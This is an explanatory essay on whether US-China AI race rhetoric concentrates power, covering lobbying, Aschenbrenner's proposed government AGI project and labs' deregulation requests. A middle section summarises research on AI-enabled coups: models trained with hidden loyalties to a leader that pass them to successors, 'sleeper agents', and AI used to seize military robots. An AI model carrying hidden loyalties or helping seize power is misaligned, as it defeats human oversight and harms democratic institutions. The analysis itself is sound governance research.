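# Does talk of an AI race with China concentrate power in a few US labs and officials?

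## The AI race story and the charge that it concentrates power

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 many American executives and officials have described the two countries as running a race that one side will win. They judge a policy by whether it helps the United States win. Critics call this race framing, and charge that it concentrates power in the heads of the frontier labs and a few officials in Washington, who get more money, more control over the technology and more legal discretion, with fewer checks on how they use them. The frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

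Defenders answer that the rivalry is real and that losing it would be worse. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argues that the world would be "much less free and open" if China's Communist Party and Chinese firms controlled its key digital technologies. The dispute matters in practice because China is now used to justify so many different policies. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the AI news site Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is even partly right, voters and legislators have a hard time distinguishing the measures that national security requires from those that are only presented that way.

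### How the race story grew

The fullest history of the AI race story is Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. Liu based it on a 2026 study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving, a foundation until recently called Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The history also covers the foundation, which funded CSET and RAND, two research institutes that in Liu's telling helped shape the Biden administration's China policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

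In 2017 China's State Council published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In American defence circles, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS were soon comparing the moment with the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer.

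In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes for the hearing, in which he had prepared the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" to the question of splitting up Facebook. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes the notes in an early report on race rhetoric.

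Defence-technology companies also had a commercial interest in the race story. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis firm Palantir, described the choice as "either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. Both firms pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. According to Transformer, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale a $249 million deal in 2022.

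The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired, linked the AI industry to the government. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a five-fold rise in Pentagon AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led it with him, founded SCSP that same month with private money and the same stated goals. AI Now treats this as the moment a talking point became an institution, which is a fair reading given the overlap in leaders and goals.

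On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems with far less computing power than people had thought necessary. The next day Wang took a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and on 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had revoked it the day R1 came out, so the model can hardly have caused the decision, even if it could justify it afterwards.

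By the autumn of 2026 the two governments were also talking. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported that at a Beijing summit in May they had agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. In September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article valued the working groups. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which does not mean superintelligence in the technical sense of AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout.

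Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement in an interview, where he also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi asked for coordination on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Talk of an AI race has therefore continued since diplomacy began, and Bessent, at least, sees no tension between the two.

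### The critics' argument

Critics of the race story first worried about safety and conflict rather than concentration of power. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) feared that both the rhetoric of a race and an actual race would lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict. They thought the rhetoric also reflected real changes in what companies and states were doing. Heather Roff, also at Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that calling the competition an arms race was inaccurate and could be dangerous. AI is many technologies, and probably most of their uses are not military. The defence think tank CNAS (2021) agreed with Roff that this is not an arms race, but added that military competition over AI still carries real risks.

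AI Now introduced the question of who benefits from talk of an AI race. It returned to the question in "AI Arms Race 2.0", a section of *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report on how the AI industry gathers power. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim have since traced the same pattern through a decade of lobbying. Their combined argument has five steps.

1. Executives and officials describe AI as a single contest with China. In the strongest version, whoever reaches AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly.
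2. Only a few firms can build the most capable models, so the country's standing in the contest comes to look the same as theirs. They become national champions, firms that the state shields or supports because its competitiveness seems to depend on them. SCSP has called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore".
3. Whatever slows these firms now looks like help for China, and whatever strengthens them looks like defence.
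4. Congress and the agencies therefore grant money, exemptions and powers that they would otherwise have refused.
5. The resulting contracts, data centres and restrictions then serve as proof that a race is on.

*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, by Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder (2026), compares how officials and online publics in the US and China talked about DeepSeek. Nvidia had weakened the chips used for DeepSeek's R1 to comply with American export rules. US officials described those chips as a loophole in the rules, and the loophole became an argument for more rules. The race story may also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing today, it may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold.

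The argument depends most on the fourth of its five steps, which has the least direct evidence. The third step is easier to document. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses tied unfettered AI development to American values and to rivalry with China, and that a number of senators then took up the connection. The study does not show that this changed any votes.

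The argument has also clearly failed at least once. In July 2021 Biden issued an order on competition that rejected the idea of tolerating monopolies at home because of monopolies abroad. AI Now reports this even though it counts against its own thesis.

### Three routes to concentration

"Power" covers several different things in this debate, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

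The most visible route is through public money, as in the Pentagon contracts, and market position, as in the defence of large firms against antitrust law. In 2021 the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued in a white paper that four bills to open up technology markets would endanger national security. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or worked with. Chen's *The Big AI State* (2026) describes the Trump administration's AI programme as an industrial policy, despite its reputation as plain deregulation. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* goes further and counts the "race" itself, once it is a national priority inside the bureaucracy, among the ways the federal government props up the industry's business.

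A firm can also gain power without receiving money, if the state stops checking what it does. The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this a "deregulation sacrifice" and blames arms-race framing for it. In 2022, an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race to argue against a federal privacy bill. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, cited it to argue against AI safety rules, writing that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese "global dominance". The argument assumes that companies in China can do as they please. AI Now's researchers point out that Beijing has passed data protection laws and taken antitrust action against the Chinese tech giants Alibaba and Tencent. They do not claim that these laws are adequate or well enforced.

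The remaining route gives power to government officials. Measures justified by national security often let them decide case by case who gets a licence and which products may be exported. Asked in November about cabinet differences over chip exports to China, Bessent told CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". This discretion can affect American companies as heavily as Chinese ones, so a lab may gain from the first two routes but lose from this one.

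A Lawfare article on technology and security attributes the end of Biden's AI order in large part to executives' warnings about China, but it also finds justifiable security arguments for export controls, investment restrictions and bans on some Chinese technology. This makes it more careful than critics who write as if every such argument were a pretext.

### Is China racing to AGI?

A good deal of evidence speaks against the strongest version of the race framing, the claim that China's leadership is trying to reach AGI first. China's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI applications through industry, and its most urgent aims are economic growth and relief from an ageing population. The country's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan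 of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign affairs think tank, told Transformer that the party's view of the technology is "very instrumental", focused on what AI can do for its goals in five years' time. Beijing has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI on the American model would need.

The US and China differ in AI spending as well as in language. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the four largest American data-centre builders planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Chinese firms concentrate on efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu, a Chinese lab with AGI ambitions, with the $13 billion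 that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI.

These figures are weaker evidence about China's intentions than they seem, because a country that cannot buy the hardware will spend less on it whatever its intentions. Chan himself attributes China's course partly to its limited access to chips and capital, and the United States has worked to limit its access to chips.

Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, speaks of exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to Silicon Valley's AGI, but the AI+ Initiative contains nothing like it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Chinese labs also keep producing models that Washington has to take seriously, including DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and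 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. These models show that the labs can compete but are little evidence of what the state wants, though a government with such labs could change course faster than its planning documents suggest.

On balance, the claim that the Chinese state is sprinting to AGI looks poorly supported. There does seem to be a broad technological rivalry, since China's 2017 plan aimed to lead in AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count at least five separate races, including races to bring AI into the armed forces and the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use.

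The Trump administration has largely stopped basing its policy on AGI, which weakens the critics' case more than they tend to admit. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Critics cannot refute that kind of race by showing that China is not sprinting to AGI.

### What Chinese commentators reply

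Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a Chinese-American race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He may be right about that specific story, but Chinese state media also track which country is ahead. Liu and Widder report that the news agency Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that put China ahead and left the US to follow. Another official article said that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that chip controls could hold China back. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were pleased but more restrained, pointing out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

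Other replies reject the race itself. In *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (2025), *South China Morning Post* columnist Brian Wong called the race to AGI a "foolhardy narrative" because unbridled development could leave everyone worse off and because the narrative leaves out every other country. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising after the May summit. China's government called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Such official statements are easy to make, and a country with less computing power has its own reasons to prefer talks to a race.

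Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She heard a Chinese participant say that this framing made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If so, it weakens restraint in both countries.

### Intent, effect and four tests

Whether the race is real and whether talk of it is self-serving are separate questions. A company can warn of a real danger because it profits from the warning, or sincerely believe in a danger that does not exist. Each question therefore needs its own evidence, about China's plans for the first and lobbyists' motives for the second.

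The word "serve" is also ambiguous. Race talk might serve the labs because they intend it to, or because it has that effect whatever they intend. Proof of intent is rare. Zuckerberg's notes come close, and the official who heard Altman's pitch drew his own conclusion, but Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. The charge that race talk concentrates power does not depend on bad faith, because a contract or exemption granted to a firm for the sake of beating China shifts just as much power when the official is sincere as when he is cynical.

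Effects can be checked, policy by policy, with four tests:

- **Did advocates invoke China?** They should have done so in public and for this policy, and not merely in speeches about AI in general.
- **Did the policy follow?** A demand that Congress or the president turned down shows ambition, and little else.
- **Did few gain, or many?** A rule that helps every start-up spreads power, even if a large lab lobbied for it.
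- **Would it have happened anyway?** Officials may have had other sufficient reasons, such as a dislike of regulation or ordinary military demand.

Pentagon AI spending easily passes the first test, since Karp, Wang and Schmidt's commission all named China. It passes the second in part, because the AI budget request more than doubled in three years but fell well short of the five-fold rise the commission wanted. The Palantir and Scale contracts were large, but two contracts are too few to settle the third test, which depends on how the rest of the money was distributed. The fourth test is the hardest because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of those three years, and the military might well have bought more AI after seeing its reception, even without a rival.

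## The proposal for a US government AGI project

The most ambitious proposal to come out of talk of an AI race with China is that the US government should take charge of building AGI. This would concentrate power by design, because one organisation would replace several competing labs. The proposal's best-known advocate accepts this but argues that leaving superintelligence to private companies would be more dangerous.

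### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligence, until the company fired him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on where AI was heading. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stands to profit if investors come to share his forecasts.

He starts from trends in AI training. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. Developers were using about three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms made that power about three times as effective. Together, these trends increased effective computing power roughly tenfold a year, and on that basis he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in the essay's introduction.

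He then expects AI to take over AI research. A hundred million AGIs, working faster than people, would make a decade's progress in a year and produce superintelligence by 2030. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter proposing a government programme, he argues that a lead of months could then decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

But Aschenbrenner thinks the labs cannot protect such a lead. He argues that their security is so weak that China could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and with them "literally a copy of superintelligence". He thinks only the intelligence services could stop a determined Chinese effort, by vetting and monitoring researchers and guarding the data centres. He considers this reason enough for a government project, even without his other arguments.

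Aschenbrenner therefore expects what he calls "The Project" to be under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and Congress would spend trillions on chips and electricity. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of national output at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today, according to the essay's figures as reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls the plan the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. But Aschenbrenner expects something looser, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and would leave most civilian uses to private companies once the danger had passed.

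The conclusion depends on all of these steps. If getting from AGI to superintelligence took ten years, a lead of a few months would matter far less, and there would be time for ordinary regulation, which Aschenbrenner concedes may suit slower progress. His security argument is also weaker than he makes it sound. It shows that the labs need the government's help to keep their secrets, but the government could help several labs without merging them.

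### Checks and balances

Aschenbrenner takes concentration of power seriously, but he worries mainly about the labs. He writes that if private companies built superintelligence, their chief executives might be able to "literally coup the US government". They would not need their employees' cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of the staff. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal.

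A government, by contrast, has courts, laws, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years," he writes. The United States does not control nuclear weapons by letting many companies own them, and he sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently. He adds that the labs' own special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

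His case against the chief executives is strong, but his case for the government has a large gap, because generals who refuse orders can only restrain a president who needs them. Even a president with nuclear weapons depends on millions of soldiers and civil servants to govern the country, and they can resign, leak or disobey. AI that could do their jobs would remove that dependence, and The Project would exist to build it. Two centuries of experience with human officials is therefore weak evidence of how well the same institutions would work without them.

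Aschenbrenner admits that he has not worked out how the checks on The Project would work in practice, and says that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out". He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials.

### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation to Congress for the year. Congress set up the Commission in 2000, and it is separate from Schmidt's earlier commission on AI. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) defines AGI as AI that would beat "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people in the field call superintelligence.

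The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". It also asked for the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's purchasing system, so suppliers would have to fill those orders before any others. A lab inside the programme could then get chips and generators ahead of a competitor outside it. The words "and others" leave room for other firms, but the proposal would mainly strengthen those already ahead.

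The Commission offered little evidence for its recommendation. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, it found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, that the United States and its allies had the advantage in advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success". The full report runs to almost 800 pages and mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends racing to build it.

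Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. Critics also noticed that the Commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

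Helberg's better argument was that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. That could be true whether or not China is racing. It supports moving quickly, but does not explain why the government should do so through one programme built around the largest companies.

### How a few people could seize power

The most detailed study of what could go wrong inside such a programme is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because anyone who wants to seize power needs help from soldiers and officials, most of whom would refuse. It argues that AI that surpasses top human experts could remove this obstacle in three ways.

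The most obvious risk is that AI systems are built to be openly loyal to a leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had decided what they should do when an order is illegal.

AI could also have secret loyalties. A lab's chief executive might order obedient AI systems to train the next generation to serve the executive in secret, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Some of these systems could eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it. Hiding a secret loyalty in a major model would be hard today because many people work on the training, but it would become much easier if AI did that work.

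The remaining danger is that a handful of people might keep exclusive access to the AI systems that are best at hacking, strategy and weapons design. They could use these systems to take over robots that the army had already deployed, or to design and build a private force before anyone noticed. They would not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out. An elected leader might not need force, and could use superhuman political advice to win elections, target opponents and dismantle the checks on the office one at a time.

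A single project makes most of this easier. When several labs are at about the same level, each can examine the others' systems, and the government can use one company's AI to monitor another's. If there were only one project, nobody outside it would know enough to find a secret loyalty in its AI, and the project's own audit would prove little because the AI it used might be compromised too. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Every government department and military branch would depend on the same supplier, so their systems would share the same hidden flaws.

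The paper illustrates this with an imaginary government programme in 2030. Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, has them build secret loyalty to him into all later models, and eventually orders the army's robots to surround the White House. The story shows that having the Senate confirm the director, as Aschenbrenner suggests, would not help much if nobody could check what the director did afterwards. It is not evidence that a director would do these things.

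Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. If they do centralise, it recommends:

- a public-private partnership in place of full nationalisation, with several companies allowed to sell access to the project's models
- oversight by congressional committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries
- written rules that the AI must follow the law, must not serve a person's or party's political gain, and must be available to more than one group
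- a division of authority among the project's senior officials, so that none of them can act alone
- military AI from more than one developer, and outside audits with full access to training data and code

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses the same problem and proposes seven safety features for a project under direct government control.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It hopes that some would survive because other powerful people would lose out if they were removed, and that most potential plotters are opportunists who would not act without an easy opening. Both hopes are plausible, but neither has been tested with technology like AGI.

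The study also sees a danger in private labs. It argues that company leaders are the people most likely to insert secret loyalties, and that the risk is serious even with several competing labs. It agrees with Aschenbrenner about this danger but disagrees with him about whether putting everything under the government would reduce it.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs that choice more broadly and identifies several advantages of a single project. American labs would no longer be tempted to skimp on safety to beat each other. The project would have more money for security and direct help from the intelligence services, and there would be fewer systems to defend. If it pooled the West's computing power, it might also build a longer lead over China, and could later use some of that lead to slow down and make its systems safe.

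Each advantage is uncertain. China might respond by centralising its own labs, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A larger organisation would probably be more bureaucratic, and would be a more attractive target for spies. Above all, a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead. The race framing that justified the project would therefore make it harder to use the time the project gained.

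The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have more resources than any one lab has now, fewer outsiders able to expose its mistakes, and closer ties to the White House. Forethought considers possible remedies, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But competing labs have to offer good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would offer them only because a policy required it to, and a later government could change that policy.

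Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but it calls the note rough and the answer very uncertain. The note lists several ways this view could be wrong. For example, it may be impossible to secure several labs well enough, or regulation may not be able to stop American companies from racing each other. The note also puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes control below ten percent, which is lower than many of the authors' colleagues put it. Someone who thought that risk was much higher might reasonably accept more concentration of power in exchange for less racing.

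They are more confident that Aschenbrenner is wrong to call centralisation inevitable. Expensive training favours fewer labs, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two labs could split the market and both make money. The government could also limit how far one lab pulled ahead, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model. The government already buys weapons from several contractors without merging them.

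Together, the two Forethought studies make a good case against the single project Aschenbrenner sketches, which leaves the checks for later, but a weaker case against single projects in general. Forethought has explored one alternative, a joint project between governments, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though it does not currently plan to continue most of that work.

### Does the race defeat itself?

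In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept most of what Aschenbrenner believes about superintelligence but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. If so, China could not stand by and might go to war to stop the United States from building it first. Both countries would hurry, making them more likely to lose control of what they built. If the United States won the race, whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over Americans, which would threaten liberal democracy.

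Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it fears the other will. They distinguish this from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

The disagreement is about how likely China is to hold back and how the harm of falling behind compares with the benefit of restraint. Suppose that if China holds back, the United States gains *g* by also holding back, because it avoids the dangers of racing. If China races, the United States loses *l* by having held back. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). If *l* is nine times *g*, the United States needs to be more than 90 percent sure that China will hold back. If *l* and *g* are equal, it needs to be more than 50 percent sure.

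Katzke and Futerman in effect think *g* is large, because a race could end in war or with nobody in control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to jointly stop short of superintelligence. Hawks think *l* is enormous and *p* is small.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against a bid for "strategic monopoly" and describes a form of deterrence meant to restrain countries that don't trust each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both done much to promote the race story. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch nuclear weapons because both would be destroyed. According to the paper, if one country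 began a project that might let it dominate the others, its rivals would have good reason to sabotage it, first through cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking its data centres. Since AI projects are easy to damage, each country would expect this and would not start. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard deterrence as promising but warn that it could lead to military escalation and would slow AI progress without stopping it for good. If labs learned to withstand cyberattacks, the only threat left would be missiles, and it would be dangerous for peace to depend on them. Deterrence would also do little to spread power at home, since a small group of officials would probably decide in secret which foreign projects to sabotage.

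The same two philosophers wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall in October 2026. The three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner claims that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe. They reply that this assumes China would not attack first, that Washington could then force its safety rules on Beijing without unacceptable consequences, and that an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. They also argue that his fear of lasting dictatorship counts against an American monopoly, which could empower a dictator in America.

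Hawks reply that restraint by one side does not oblige the other to hold back. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says "the race to superintelligence is already on" and counts Chinese labs as genuine contenders even without spying. It cites Chinese plans to spend the equivalent of about $250 billion on infrastructure, though it says only that this "could be viewed" as the start of a national push for superintelligence.

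The reply is stronger when applied to the future. Even if the Chinese government is not racing now, it could start later, and an agreement would be worth little if nobody could verify it. Rendall and his co-authors accept that verification is a central problem, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research and in sharing safety methods even with a rival, as the United States did with locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

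*America's Superintelligence Project* also discusses the concentration of power more openly than Aschenbrenner does. Like him, it supports a national project, but it warns that superintelligence would concentrate power "in unprecedented ways" and that traditional checks and balances were not designed for it. This undercuts his main reassurance.

### What has happened since

Aschenbrenner's technical forecast has held up better than his political one. In August 2024, Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed far more scrutiny. Many forecasters have since moved closer to that prediction. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its estimates in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human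 AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

No government project has followed in the form he predicted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are still rival companies. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, is privately funded and does not include OpenAI's competitors, though an article in The New Atlantis said it looked like a step towards The Project. Stargate's yearly budget is about what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today.

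The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closer to the proposal in its language, since the order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, with help from private companies, to speed up research. It does not merge the AI labs or give the government control of their best models.

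The call for an AGI project has so far shifted little power, if the measure is whether the government adopted the policy. It may be too early to judge, because Aschenbrenner expected a project by 2028, and forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner could revive the idea. Officials have also found that they can direct a lab without owning it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

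## China as an argument against state AI laws and federal testing

Technology companies have asked the US government for many favours in the name of beating China. The most contested are relief from state AI laws and from federal testing of new models, since both would leave the labs with fewer outside checks. Congress has so far refused to override the state laws. President Trump was easier to persuade on testing, and in May 2026 he postponed an order on it within a day of hearing objections from the industry.

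### What the labs asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited public comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) submitted five groups of requests on 13 March and cited China as a reason for each.

| What OpenAI wanted | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
| Preemption: a federal rule that overrides state laws on the security of frontier models, for companies that volunteer to work with the government | States can enforce their laws against American companies more easily than against Chinese ones |
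| Export rules that promote American AI abroad, with worldwide bans on Huawei's chips | China will press poorer countries to adopt its own AI systems |
| Legal protection for training on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same works without asking |
| Tax credits, loans, faster permits and priority orders for power equipment | Investors' money will otherwise flow to projects that the Communist Party backs |
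| Faster government approval and purchase of AI, and money for custom national security models | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces |

The complaint about state laws has some basis. A state attorney general can fine a company in San Francisco far more easily than one in Hangzhou. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but most bills never become law. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force that summer.

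OpenAI wrote that relief from state laws would help companies "of all sizes". Its example of a harmful law was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have affected few start-ups. OpenAI more openly favoured leading companies when it suggested a fast route through the government's security approval for AI tools, with criteria that could include having a model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark.

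On copyright, OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to think that America would lose at once if its labs had to pay for data, and observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of it. (Platformer's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

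Google (2025) also asked for preemption and for freedom to train on copyrighted works. It argued that a "fragmented regulatory environment" would slow development, and did not mention China in making its case for preemption. The largest companies would probably have wanted to escape state laws even without a foreign rival.

Anthropic (2025) used DeepSeek to argue for more government involvement. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test powerful models quickly, whether foreign or American. If evidence showed critical risks to national security, it said, developers should have to test for them. Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on chips, but its national security proposals left state laws alone. Meta told the White House that export controls on freely downloadable models would take the United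 States out of the race. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the companies wanted different things. They could all use the race to argue for their policies, but it did not settle which policy would help America win.

### The hearing on winning the race

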